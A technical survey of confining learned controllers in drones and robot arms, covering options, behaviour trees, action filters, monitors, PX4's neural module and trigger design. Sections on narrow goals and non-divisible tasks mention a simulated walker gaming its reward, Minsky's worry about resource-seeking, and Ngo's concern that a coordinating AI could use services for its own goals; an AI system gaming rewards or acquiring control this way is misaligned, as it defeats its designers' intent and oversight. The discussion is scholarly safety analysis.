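# Confining learned controllers to bounded sub-tasks in robots and drones

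## What it means to confine a learned controller

Most robots run on control code that engineers write by hand and can analyse with equations. A growing number also use neural networks, which learn from data or by trial and error. These networks can handle effects that nobody has managed to describe with equations, but their behaviour is much harder to check. Confining a learned controller means letting the network run one bounded part of the robot's task, while ordinary code controls when the network starts and stops and limits the commands it can give. Advocates say this limits the damage a network can do when it makes a mistake.

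A drone inspecting a road bridge might take off from the river bank, fly to the first pier, move slowly along the concrete a metre or two away while a camera records cracks, then fly back and land. Take-off, transit and landing are routine, and hand-designed code handles them well. Flying beside the pier is harder because wind bends around large surfaces. *Physics-infused Learning for Aerial Manipulator in Winds and Near-Wall Environments* (2026) simulates a small drone beside a tall building, using a simplified model of the airflow, and shows that the force on the drone can change markedly with its distance from the wall. In the bridge example, a network trained in gusts controls the drone only while it is beside the pier.

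Effects like these are the reason to use a network at all. According to *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), learned control has its clearest advantage over classical optimal control when the engineer's model omits something, such as wind. Working systems already combine learned and conventional code. *Aerial Inspection Behaviors via RL-based Quadrotor Control for Under-canopy Forest Environments* (2026) describes a drone on which conventional planners choose the order of the inspection points and a collision-free path between them, while a network turns the drone's state into motor speeds. That network flies the drone the whole way, whereas the network in the bridge example flies only part of the route.

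### State, policy and feedback

The drone's state is the set of quantities that matter for what happens next, such as its position, velocity and tilt. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, write the motion of a robot as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where xₖ is the state at time step k, uₖ the command to the motors, wₖ a disturbance such as a gust, and f the physics that connects them. A policy π is a rule that turns the state into the next command, uₖ = π(xₖ). The robot measures its state, computes a command, applies it and measures again, and this cycle is the feedback loop. In the drone software that Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built for a surveillance task, the code that steers between waypoints runs every 10 milliseconds.

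In a conventional control loop, the engineer writes π as a formula and has a model of f. With both, the engineer may be able to prove, for instance, that the drone stays within half a metre of its path as long as no gust exceeds a stated strength, though the proof applies only where the model is accurate.

In a learned controller, π is a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the network's commands score well on the situations in the training data. The trained network is a function approximator, which matches a good but unknown policy closely where the training data were dense, with no guarantee elsewhere. A network trained on gusts up to 8 metres per second will still produce a motor command at 14, but training never scored its commands at that speed. A poor command can then push the drone into a state even less like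 the training data, and because that state is the network's next input, the errors can compound.

Desai and colleagues had a data-driven controller fly a drone repeatedly in a figure of eight. In some runs the drone kept close to the path, and in others it strayed dangerously. Conventional code also flew unsafely in the same tests. The stock controller of PX4, an off-the-shelf autopilot that the team did not tune further for safety, overshot at high speed on paths that ran into obstacles.

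Networks sometimes work on unfamiliar inputs. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests on a 39-gram drone whose thrust-to-weight ratio lay outside the training range. Gusts of up to 2.5 metres per second, a light breeze, raised its average tracking error by only 0.016 metres. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) also reports success outside the training range. Caltech's *Rapid Adaptation of Deep Learning Teaches Drones to Survive Any Weather* gives the top wind speed in those tests as twice that in the network's training. But Neural-Fly's network supplies a model of the wind's forces, which an adaptive controller keeps correcting in flight, so the result is weak evidence for how a network that commands the motors alone would perform. A network may well work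 outside its training data, but nobody can say in advance whether it will.

### Where a module starts and ends

A module is a policy, learned or conventional, that handles one part of the task. Researchers still use the definition in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which calls a module an "option" and writes it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The robot may start the option only from a state in the set I. It then follows the policy π, and after each step the option ends with probability β, which depends on the robot's current state. The paper's example is a hand-written policy for docking with a battery charger. The set I contains the states in which the charger is in sight, and β equals 1 once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

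For the drone's gust module, the initiation set I might contain the states in which the drone is within three metres of the concrete, the battery holds more than 40 per cent and the measured wind is below 8 metres per second. β would equal 1 when the pass along the pier is complete or when any of those conditions fails. Sutton and colleagues assume that an option can continue only where it could also have started, so π needs to be defined only over I. This is the main advantage when π is a network, because the training data have to cover only I, not the rest of the flight. If the wind jumps to 14 metres per second halfway along the pier, β ends the module, but the drone is still a metre from the concrete in a strong wind, so another module has to be able to start from there.

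A plain option cannot time out, because β depends only on the current state, not on how long the option has been running. The 1999 definition therefore allows a variant whose policy and termination may depend on everything since the option started. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) defines modules that each have a policy, entry conditions, exit conditions and a maximum number of steps. It also requires the exit states of one module to lie either wholly inside or wholly outside the entry states of another, so that the choice of next module never depends on exactly where the last one stopped.

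Confinement requires the termination condition β to be outside the network's control. The definition of options doesn't ensure this, as they were designed to speed up learning and planning. A module's sandbox is the set of limits that a designer imposes from outside on when it runs, for how long and what it may command. A trigger is a stated condition that starts a module, stops it or passes control to another. Neary and colleagues note that where a robot cannot observe its full state, either its observations must be enough to recognise an exit condition or someone must design an external mechanism to end the module. They assume that such a mechanism exists, but building one is a good part of the work on a real bridge, where the wind estimate is noisy.

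### State machines and behaviour trees

The selector decides which module runs next. Its oldest common form is the finite state machine, a diagram with one box per module and an arrow for each permitted change. The drone's would go from take-off to transit, inspection, transit again and then landing. If the drone must also land when its battery runs low, every other box needs an arrow to landing. Ögren and Sprague (2022) point out in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* that N modules allow up to N² such arrows, each of which makes one module depend on another.

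A behaviour tree replaces the arrows with a common interface. At a fixed rate the tree sends a signal, a "tick", down from its root. Any module that receives the tick reports success, failure or running. Conditions, such as a battery check, report only success or failure. Two kinds of node combine the reports. A sequence node works through its children from left to right and goes on to the next only when the last has succeeded. A fallback node goes on to the next only when the last has failed. (The fallback node is a piece of bookkeeping and is distinct from a fallback controller, the trusted controller that takes over in danger.) The bridge drone could run on this tree:

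- Sequence
  - Fallback: "battery sufficient and work left?", otherwise return and land
  - Fallback: "at a safe height?", otherwise take off
  - Fallback: "close to the pier?", otherwise fly there
  - Learned gust module

Each tick starts from the top. If the battery runs low while the network is flying, the first condition fails at the next tick, the landing module returns "running", and the tick does not reach the network. The design therefore needs no explicit transition from inspection to landing.

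Ögren and Sprague treat every tree as a controller paired with a report of success, failure or running. The report divides the possible states into three regions, S, F and R. For a node with two children, the regions combine as follows.

| | Sequence | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Second child runs when | the first has succeeded | the first has failed |
| Success region | S₁ ∩ S₂ | S₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ S₂) |
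| Failure region | F₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ F₂) | F₁ ∩ F₂ |
| Running region | R₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ R₂) | R₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ R₂) |

A designer can use this algebra to work out that the network flies the drone in exactly those states where all three fallback nodes report success. The designer can also use it to find mistakes. For example, if the landing module reports success on touchdown, the first fallback node also succeeds, the tick moves on, and the drone takes off again with a flat battery. The designer can prevent this by having the landing module report "running" for as long as the drone is on the ground. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case, in which a robot moves back and forth forever between an object and its delivery point because two conditions are in the wrong order, even though every module works.

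Iovino and colleagues gave a behaviour tree and a state machine the same low-level skills on a mobile robot that fetched and placed objects, first in simulation and then on real hardware. The robot behaved the same whichever one controlled it, which suggests that the choice may not matter for safety. It does affect maintenance, because the effort needed to add or remove a behaviour is constant in a tree but grows with the size of a fault-tolerant state machine. Industry still prefers state machines, which are simpler to design and have a longer record.

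### Splitting, limiting and watching

Writers on confined learning often run together three measures that a designer can adopt separately.

Splitting the task determines which states the network operates in but doesn't limit what the network does in them. Even if the bridge drone's tree were perfect, the network could still fly the drone into the pier at full throttle during the one stretch where the tree gives it control.

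An action filter limits the module's commands with code that alters or blocks a command before it reaches the motors. It might cap the tilt at 15 degrees and the speed at half a metre per second. Brunke and colleagues class such caps as input constraints, distinct from state constraints, which limit where the robot may be. The distinction matters because a drone two metres from the pier, flying at the permitted half metre per second, can reach it in four seconds without any command exceeding its cap.

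A monitor enforces state constraints by checking the drone's state and passing control to a fallback controller when danger is near. This doesn't require splitting the task, since a monitor can also check an end-to-end policy, a single network that runs the whole task. But Desai and colleagues report that some earlier designs put a single monitor and fallback controller around one large system, which made both difficult or impossible to design and verify. If that holds generally, the main benefit of splitting the task may be that it makes monitors and fallback controllers possible to build.

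Published designs tend to contain all three. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, place a learned module in a behaviour tree below an emergency module, which acts whenever safety is at risk. If the learned module exceeds a time limit, a conventional module finishes the job. The tree sets the order of priority, but the proof of safety relies on a guard, which is the emergency module, and a limit on how far the system's state can move in one time step. Within that limit, the learned module may do anything. If a drone with all three measures never hit the pier, finding out which of them had prevented a collision would require removing them one at a time.

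### Where the idea came from

Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the dominant view in AI in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot's control system should consist of sensing, planning and execution. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the system by behaviour instead. His bottom layer avoided objects, the next wandered about, and the one above that headed for places in the distance. A higher layer could suppress the outputs of a lower one, but the lower one kept running, so the robot still behaved sensibly if the higher layer produced nothing in time. The newer layer therefore overrides the well-tested one, which is the opposite of how a monitor works. The Simplex architecture lets the trusted part override the new one. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing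 Systems*, presented it as a way to upgrade factory and defence systems while they were running, even if the new module had errors, because a simple, trusted controller stands by to take over. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, saw the same principle in the Boeing 777, whose complex main flight controller is backed up by a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

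Options came from reinforcement learning. Behaviour trees came from computer games, whose programmers had large sets of ready-made skills to combine and so, according to Ögren and Sprague, met the drawbacks of state machines before roboticists did. Ögren's *Increasing Modularity of UAV Control Systems using Computer Game Behavior Trees* (2012) argued for using the trees in drones. Colledanchise and Ögren's *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems* (2014) traced their strengths back to Brooks's layers and to sequential composition, the practice of chaining controllers so that each ends where the next can begin. Separately, *Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems* (Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues, 2011) applied the term "sandboxing" to software that runs physical machinery and is too large, too costly or too poorly modelled to verify in full. *Sandboxing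 Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021) extended it to systems with random disturbances and listed deep neural networks among the controllers that need it. Sandboxing in their sense means enforcing safety properties on the physical system while an unverified controller runs it, which is a kind of guarding and does not require splitting the task.

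## Splitting the task and deciding which modules may be learned

Supporters of confinement claim that, compared with a network that runs the whole task, a confined one encounters fewer kinds of situations, controls fewer things and runs for a limited time. They also claim that engineers can test or replace it without touching the rest of the system. Each advantage depends on a different design choice, so a system can have some and lack others.

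### What secures each advantage

Entry conditions determine the situations in which the network runs. Gudimella, Story and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks*, give every module a validity region, their version of an option's initiation set, to keep it out of states it never explored in training. The designer can make this region smaller in operation than in training. For example, a network trained in gusts up to 8 metres per second might run only in gusts up to 6. But the region can be defined only by quantities the robot measures. If a drone measures the wind's speed but not its direction, a gust within the speed limit passes the check even if it comes from a direction that was absent from training.

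The choice of outputs determines what the network can command. In the same work, a network stacks one block on another by moving six joints of a simulated arm. Fixed code keeps the fingers closed, so the network cannot drop the block by opening them. O'Reilly's *Building Blocks for Machine Teaching*, a book chapter for engineers, recommends such limits because they shorten training. A network that cannot control the elbow while the wrist is turning never has to learn to keep the elbow still.

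An external timer limits how long the network runs. Gudimella and colleagues stop each skill after 50 steps, or two and a half seconds at 20 steps per second. This stops a module that has got stuck, but it does little against a fast mistake, since a drone a metre from a pier can hit it sooner than that.

Engineers can test or replace a module on its own only if it has a fixed interface, with the same inputs, outputs, entry conditions and exit conditions whatever is inside. Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposes building advanced AI out of many bounded services, counts such interfaces among the safety advantages of these systems, because engineers can test each component separately and reuse those that have proved reliable. Gudimella and colleagues add that a team can replace hand-written code with a network without changing anything else. They also concede that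 two modules need coordinating when one starts from the state in which the other ended. For example, if a new gust module finishes its pass along the pier at twice the old one's speed, the transit module takes over a drone moving faster than any in its tests.

### Machine teaching

Microsoft's *How Machine Teaching works* describes a three-step procedure for splitting a task and deciding which parts a controller should learn. Engineers first question experienced operators and split the task into skills that a controller can practise separately. They then decide which skills run in sequence, which run in parallel and which are alternatives. Finally, they pick the simplest technology that can perform each skill. For skills that involve actions, that may be control theory, optimisation or expert rules, or a neural network where the controller has to learn its strategy.

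Microsoft's *Design a brain for Soap Extruder scenario* uses the example of a machine that heats soap and pushes it through a die to form bars. The engineers ask operators what they see, what they think it means and what they do about it. Chunks of soap outside the machine mean oily soap was heated wrongly, so the operator changes the heat. If throughput drops with dry soap, the screw is still set up for oily soap, so the operator changes both the heat and the screw speed. A rough bar means the die has moved off centre. The resulting design has one module for oily soap, one for dry soap and one that adjusts the die for both kinds of soap. A selector chooses between the oily and dry modules.

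Microsoft uses a neural network for that selector because the line between oily and dry soap shifts with colour, ingredients and conditions. The network trains on clearly oily and clearly dry soaps, then has to classify the ones in between, which are least like its training data. Function approximators are least reliable on such inputs. The extruder is a design exercise without measured results, so it doesn't show how often such a selector would choose wrongly.

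As a rule of thumb, O'Reilly's chapter recommends writing the selector by hand if someone can state the selection as a set of rules, and training it otherwise. Its example of a hand-written selector switches an office building's cooling between a daytime module and a night-time one. As printed, the code runs the daytime module when the hour is at least 9 and at most 5. No hour satisfies both conditions, so the night module would run all day. Anyone who reads the line can find this mistake, but in a trained selector it would show up only in how the building behaved. A designer who does train the selector can still restrict it by action masking, which sets the probability of any forbidden choice to zero. An O'Reilly example uses masking to make a simulated walker lift, plant and swing its legs in the right order.

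The chapter also suggests looking for decisions made at different speeds as a quick way to find where a task splits. Its example is Cassie, a two-legged robot that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley taught to walk. Simple feedback controllers adjust the joints many times a second. Above them, a network selects a walking pattern from a stored library and decides how to carry it out. A filter smooths the network's output before it reaches the joints. The robot needs a new pattern only when the ground or the walking conditions change. The bridge drone corrects its motors hundreds of times a second, changes course every few seconds, and perhaps once a flight decides whether to abandon the inspection.

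Other tasks split by operating conditions. When Microsoft built a controller to cool seven buildings on its campus, the operators said the job needed four skills, and data from the cooling plant showed that the plant behaved differently in each of four temperature ranges.

The rule of the simplest technology leaves little for a network to do in a drone mission. *Hybrid Autonomy Framework for a Future Mars Science Helicopter* (Di Pierno, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) divides a flight into phases that include take-off, mission, landing and emergency landing. A state machine switches between the phases, a behaviour tree runs the steps within each, and a separate program monitors the battery, the motors and the quality of the position estimate. The PX4 autopilot handles low-level flight control. The team tested the design in simulation and in the field. A designer could add a learned gust module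 to the mission phase without changing the other phases.

Machine teaching doesn't guarantee that outcome. Microsoft's own walking-robot example uses networks for all three leg movements and for the selector, on the grounds that each is hard to write by hand. The procedure is meant to produce controllers that learn quickly and work well, and it can result in a neatly divided system in which every part is a network.

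### A robot arm built from concept networks

Gudimella and colleagues at the company Bonsai tested this way of building a controller, which they call a concept network. It is a tree whose leaves are skills, learned or conventional, and whose branching points are selectors. Their simulated arm had to pick up a rectangular block and place it precisely on a cube. The starting positions of the block and cube varied by up to 10 centimetres in each horizontal direction, and their orientations by up to one radian, or about 57 degrees.

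The team first planned four modules: reach the block, grasp it, carry it to the cube and stack it. Grasping was hard to learn as a single skill with their training algorithm, so they split it into lining up the hand and lifting. They trained networks for lining up, lifting and stacking, and used inverse kinematics for reaching and carrying, the two movements between work areas. Inverse kinematics is the standard calculation of the joint angles that put a hand at a given point. After freezing the three trained networks, the team trained two more as selectors, one for the two halves of grasping and one for the whole task.

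The main selector learned from 22,000 simulated time steps. An earlier system by Popov and colleagues, which trained a single network for the same task, needed about a million, and the paper reports a 45-fold reduction. The 22,000 steps and the 45-fold reduction both leave out the earlier training of the individual skills. Lining up and stacking took roughly two to three million steps, and in one run the network had still not learned to lift after 7.5 million. The reduction therefore comes from assembling skills that already exist, so it matters much more to a company that reuses its modules than to one building its first system.

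The team saw no failures in 500 simulated episodes. Even if all 500 were runs of the full task, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The paper's safety argument depends on the validity regions, but the team reports no trial with the regions switched off, so the experiment can't show how many failures they prevented.

A drone would also need a different response when the selector makes a bad choice. When the arm's selector picks a module outside its validity region, the module returns a command to do nothing, and the selector learns not to pick it there. An arm can safely do nothing for a moment, but a drone has to keep adjusting its motors to stay in the air. Gudimella and colleagues mention masking out ineligible modules instead, which would suit a drone better as long as some eligible module always remains.

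### How far down the network's commands reach

A designer who has decided that a network will fly the drone beside the pier still has to decide what the network outputs. A quadrotor has four motors and no other controls. To move sideways it has to tilt, and to tilt it has to run the motors on one side harder than those on the other. Conventional autopilots handle this with a cascade of controllers:

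- A position controller turns the distance to the next waypoint into a velocity.
- A velocity controller turns that into a tilt and a total thrust.
- An attitude controller turns the tilt into body rates, meaning how fast the drone should rotate about each of its axes.
- A rate controller turns the body rates into torques, and a control allocator works out the force that each motor must produce.

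A network's output can enter the cascade at several points, and the conventional code below that point keeps running.

| The network outputs | Conventional code still below it | What a run of bad outputs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | The whole cascade | Send the drone, in stable flight, to the wrong place |
| Velocities | Velocity, attitude and rate controllers, allocator | Fly it into the pier, at a speed the code can cap |
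| Body rates and total thrust | Rate controller, allocator | Roll it over or drop it |
| Motor forces | None | Anything the motors can do |

The bridge example capped tilt at 15 degrees and speed at half a metre per second. These caps are easy to apply to a network that outputs velocities, because the network commands the speed and the code below it commands the tilt. When a network outputs motor forces, neither speed nor tilt is a command, and capping each motor's force helps very little. Suppose a 1.2-kilogram drone is hovering, with each motor producing about 2.9 newtons. The network then raises the force of the two motors on one side by 1 newton and lowers the other two by the same amount. Total thrust is unchanged, and each motor's force is still within its normal range. If the motors sit 10 centimetres from the roll axis and the drone's moment of inertia is 0.01 kg m² (both assumed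 for illustration), the drone rolls onto its side in about 0.28 seconds.

Researchers have placed learned controllers at several of these levels. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) mentions one earlier drone whose network commands total thrust and body rates, and another whose larger onboard computer runs the network and sends higher-level commands to the autopilot. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a learned policy in the outer loop, the slower upper part of the cascade, and adds a predictor that estimates outside forces from the drone's recent states and commands. That design is meant for sudden disturbances, which suggests that a gust module may not need to control the motors.

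Hegre and colleagues chose motor control partly for speed. A network running on the flight controller avoids the delay of passing messages from a second computer, and the team thinks its high update rate could help with very agile flight.

### PX4's neural module

Hegre and colleagues' module is now an experimental part of PX4. According to PX4's *Neural Networks*, it replaces the entire controller structure and the control allocator. The network takes 15 inputs: the distance to the target point (three numbers), the drone's orientation (six), its velocity (three) and its rate of rotation (three). It outputs four motor forces. The network is tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and 3,236 adjustable numbers. It computes a command in 93.4 microseconds, and on the team's hardware it ran 650 times a second.

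The network's only task is to fly the drone to a point and keep it there. None of its 15 inputs describes the battery or the pier, and wind affects them only through the drone's motion. Drexler argues that restricting a component's inputs is a way to control it, because a component cannot perform a task that needs information it lacks. This network can't inspect something else, but for the same reason it can't avoid the pier. If the target point is inside the concrete, it will still steer the drone toward it. Within this narrow task, though, it controls every motion the drone can make.

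In the team's flight test, PX4's ordinary position mode took off, the network took over in mid-air and flew a square, and the ordinary mode landed the drone. The test was indoors, with cameras tracking the drone's position. Position and velocity largely matched the simulation, but the motor commands matched less well, which the team attributes to poor estimates of how quickly the motors respond. If the network had commanded velocities, the conventional control loops below it would have compensated for much of that error.

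PX4 keeps several functions outside the neural network. *Neural Network Module* explains that the module registers as a separate flight mode and declares what it needs to run, such as a position estimate. If a requirement is missing, PX4 blocks the switch into that mode. The pilot can switch back to the ordinary controllers at any time. PX4's announcement of version 1.17, the first stable release with the module, says that all of the autopilot's safety nets stay in place.

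Those safety nets include failsafes, which are automatic responses to problems such as a lost radio link, and their protection depends partly on settings. A module can send PX4 a message that defers failsafes or stops the drone from disarming itself. The example module doesn't send this message, but an engineer adapting it could add it. The PX4 release notes also list a change that turns off the failsafe for remaining flight time by default, so a designer who relies on it has to turn it back on.

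These measures either keep the network from starting or take control of the motors away from it. None alters its commands while it is flying. In the illustration above, the drone was on its side after 0.28 seconds, too soon for a pilot to notice the problem and reach for a switch. PX4 describes the module as a path for research and bench testing, not a replacement for the production controller.

PX4's *RAPTOR* describes a second experimental module, a single learned controller that flies many kinds of quadrotor without retuning. PX4's *Neural Network Control* notes that engineers can replace RAPTOR's policy alone by loading a new one from a memory card, whereas changing the first module's network means rebuilding the firmware it is compiled into. The first network was also trained for one particular airframe, and PX4 says that it might work on others but recommends retraining. A validity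 region defined only by position, speed and wind would not detect a change of airframe.

### A narrow goal and the means to reach it

One objection to confinement is that limiting a system's goal does not limit how the system pursues it. Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in conversation around 1990 that a system whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery.

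Drexler replies that the argument applies to goals of unlimited scope and duration. His talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018) describes AI systems as performing services in bounded time with bounded resources. For example, once a program has translated a sentence, acquiring more computers would not help it with that task. If its training also penalises resource use and side effects, stronger optimisation should reduce both.

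The objection still holds on a smaller scale for a drone controller with 3,236 adjustable numbers, even though such a controller won't plan a takeover. O'Reilly's chapter describes a simulated two-legged robot that earned points for moving forward and lost 100 for falling over. Networks trained on that reward found several ways to collect the points without walking. In one, the robot balanced on one knee and dragged itself along with the other leg. The method came as a surprise even though the goal was narrow and the training penalised falling.

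A mild form of Drexler's remedy is already common practice. For example, the reward that Hegre and colleagues used in training includes terms for velocity, the size of the motor commands and changes between consecutive commands. But designers can penalize only the side effects they think of, and a penalty in training doesn't constrain what the network does in states that training never covered.

O'Reilly's chapter instead restricted how each of the walking robot's hips and knees could move in each phase of the step. The networks still made many mistakes, but they spent no time on movements that didn't resemble walking. The equivalent for the gust module is to let the network output only velocities and to cap them. I would rely more on this kind of limit than on a well-chosen goal, because it holds regardless of what the network has learned.

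### Tasks that do not divide cleanly

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a response to Drexler's proposal, argues that many complex tasks don't split into separable parts. His example is writing the response itself, which drew on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. He can't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo accepts that advanced systems may well contain modules, but he thinks it would be uncompetitive to require people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules connect, when training could find a better arrangement. He concludes that powerful services will be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones will be hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

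Drexler's report argues that end-to-end training works well within a task, but that a system with broad abilities has many tasks, and a component trained in depth on one thing can serve several of them. A driving system trained only on roads may rarely meet a child chasing a ball. A separate model of how people behave could learn about that from playgrounds, where children often chase balls. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler grants that large language models combine broad abilities in a single system, which "significantly (but not decisively)" undercuts his argument that unified systems would be too complex. He still finds that people adapt such models to particular tasks when they use them.

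Evidence from robots gives both sides some support. The aircraft maker Bell built a system that lands a drone by sight, using one network to process the camera images and another to fly the landing. The first network passes on quantities such as the position of the landing zone's centre and the drone's tilt, which an engineer can check against measurements. Ngo would argue that the images contain much more than a few such numbers, and that a network trained end to end could use the rest. Trials against end-to-end policies would be needed to measure how much performance is lost by splitting the task this way.

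In some tasks, the parts affect each other too strongly to separate. O'Reilly's chapter describes a two-armed robot that learned, in simulation, to help lift a table by following a partner's lead. Its designers gave it one skill for lifting and one for levelling. Because lifting can tilt the table, the robot has to keep alternating between them, and the chapter warns that designers cannot train the two separately and then run them side by side. Similarly, a quadrotor cannot hold its position in a wind without tilting. Autopilots handle this by nesting the tilt loop inside the position loop. The tilt loop is so much faster that the position loop can treat a requested tilt as immediate, which is a good reason to split the task by timescale. When the coupled parts run at similar speeds, Gudimella and colleagues suggest training them together as one module and separating them afterwards.

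Ngo also worries about whatever combines the modules. He argues that an overseer directing many services through a long and unfamiliar task would need a broad understanding of the world, and could then use the services for its own goals. This worry hardly applies to the bridge drone, whose selector is a behaviour tree with three conditions. It applies a little more to the soap extruder and the robot arm, whose selectors are trained networks, though each has only a handful of options. When a network chooses the module, the conditions for starting and stopping each one have to protect the robot from a bad choice as well as from a bad command.

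## Setting the triggers that start and stop each module

A trigger can fire when the robot reaches a certain state, when time runs out, when confidence in the network drops, or when a fault occurs. Each kind detects failures that the others miss.

State triggers switch from one module in the plan to the next when the drone reaches an expected state. For example, take-off ends and transit begins when the drone reaches its cruising height. These triggers fail when the expected state never comes. If a headwind holds the drone just short of the end of the pier, the condition "pass complete" stays false and the network keeps flying the drone until something else stops it. A time limit would stop the network in that case, but it also cuts off a slow pass that is going well.

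A confidence trigger stops the network when its inputs look unlike its training data. A common way to build one is to train several networks on the same data and compare their commands, which tend to be similar where the data were dense and to differ elsewhere. This can catch problems that nobody set a threshold for, such as a gust from a direction absent from the training data. But the networks can also produce the same wrong command, so a confidence trigger should be used in addition to the fixed limits, not in place of them.

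Fault triggers respond to broken equipment or software, such as a rangefinder that keeps repeating one reading or a network that misses the deadline for its next command.

The table below covers the whole bridge flight. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real team would take them from flight tests. The table adds a retreat module, in which conventional code flies the drone straight out from the pier, because the transit module is designed to start in open air.

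| Module running | Trigger | Kind | What runs next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Height above 10 m for 2 s | State | Transit |
| Take-off | 30 s without reaching 10 m | Time | Return and land |
| Transit | Within 3 m of the pier, speed below 0.5 m/s, wind below 6 m/s for 5 s, battery above 40% | State | Learned gust module |
| Transit | Battery below 40% | State | Return and land |
| Transit | Three minutes at the pier waiting for the wind to drop | Time | Return and land |
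| Learned gust module | Pass complete | State | Retreat |
| Learned gust module | Wind above 8 m/s, distance to the pier below 0.7 m or above 3.5 m, or battery below 30% | State | Retreat |
| Learned gust module | 90 s since it started | Time | Retreat |
| Learned gust module | Comparison networks disagree for 0.2 s | Confidence | Retreat |
| Learned gust module | Two distance sensors differ by more than 0.3 m, or a command is late | Fault | Retreat |
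| Retreat | 6 m from the pier, speed below 0.5 m/s | State | Transit to the next pass, or return and land if none is left |
| Retreat | 20 s without reaching 6 m | Time | Return and land |
| Return and land | On the ground | State | Nothing, until a person resets the drone |
| Any | Motor fault or no position estimate | Fault | Descend at once, even into the river |

Every time limit here triggers a retreat or a landing, not the next stage of the job. A robot-arm experiment shows what can go wrong when elapsed time also triggers the ordinary handovers.

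### Handing over by the clock

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, studied a simulated task in which two robot arms bring a peg and a plate together and push the peg into a hole. An episode lasts 500 steps and counts as a success only if the peg is in the hole at the last step. The system's documentation described four modules, for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, but when the team read the code, they found that these labels had no effect on training. Each module was a separate network that had learned the whole task from the standard starting position. During an episode, a clock passed control to the next network every 62 steps, going through all four twice. Qin and colleagues stress that the experiment therefore doesn't test a task divided into phases.

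In the team's first comparison, the four modules beat a single network, with an average peak success of 55.6 per cent against 13.3, but they had ten times as much training. The team then gave a single network the same budget as the four together, 1.6 million simulated steps, and trained each arrangement four times with different random seeds. They measured how often a peg that had gone fully into the hole was still there at the end of the episode. Averaged over the seeds, the share was 0.734 for the single network and 0.023 for the rotation. The single network's worst seed scored 0.519 and the rotation's best 0.034. An exact test gives p = 0.029, the lowest value possible with four seeds on each side, or 0.057 after correction for a second comparison.

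The second comparison replaced the clock with a selector trained to imitate it from the robot's state. Three of the four seeds scored 0.067 or less, but the fourth reached 0.326. A selector that reads the state can sometimes leave a successful module in control, which a clock never does.

The schedule probably caused the loss. Whichever network inserted the peg lost control at the next change, at most 66 steps later, to a network whose own way of doing the task might pull the peg out again. An option has a termination condition β to prevent this, and the rotation had none. Qin and colleagues reran the rotation's trained networks with one extra rule, under which the module in control when the peg went in kept control until the end. The share rose on every seed, from an average of 0.112 to 0.571, and overall success rose from 3.3 to 26.7 per cent. (The clock's figure is 0.112 here rather than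 0.023 because this test used only the final networks from each run.) Four improvements out of four are weak evidence, since chance would move all four seeds in the same direction one time in eight. But the rule changed only the handover, and on two of the seeds the share rose from zero to at least 0.6.

The rule can't help when the peg never goes in. The rotation inserted the peg in only 28.0 per cent of episodes, compared with 68.8 per cent for the single network, so the rotation had some weakness besides bad handovers.

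### When one module ends where the next cannot start

Even with a well-placed stop condition, the next module has to start from whatever state the last one ended in. A learned module's final states vary, and some may be unlike anything in the next module's training. An engineer can retrain the second module to start from all of the first module's final states, but more varied starting states usually lead to more varied final states, so the third module then has to handle an even wider range.

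In *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) measured this on a simulated arm that assembled an IKEA table and chair, each in four steps. They trained a separate skill for each step, with the furniture parts within 2 centimetres and 3 degrees of their usual positions. They then compared two ways of joining the skills. The older method retrains each skill on the states in which the previous one ended. On the chair, it learned the first three steps but not the last, and never completed the assembly.

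Lee and colleagues' method also changes how the earlier skill ends. An extra network learns to distinguish between states from which the next skill has succeeded and states in which the current skill tends to finish. The current skill earns a bonus for finishing in a state that the network classifies as the first kind. Complete assemblies rose from 0 to 56 per cent for the chair and from 59 to 87 per cent for the table.

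A single network trained on the whole job for the same 200 million training steps completed, on average, less than one of the job's four steps. So dividing the task helped a great deal here, whereas the clocked rotation did worse than a single network. In Lee and colleagues' system, unlike the rotation, each skill trained on a separate part of the job and stopped when that part was done. The system also had help that a real robot would lack, because the simulator could start training at any step and signaled to the arm when each step was complete.

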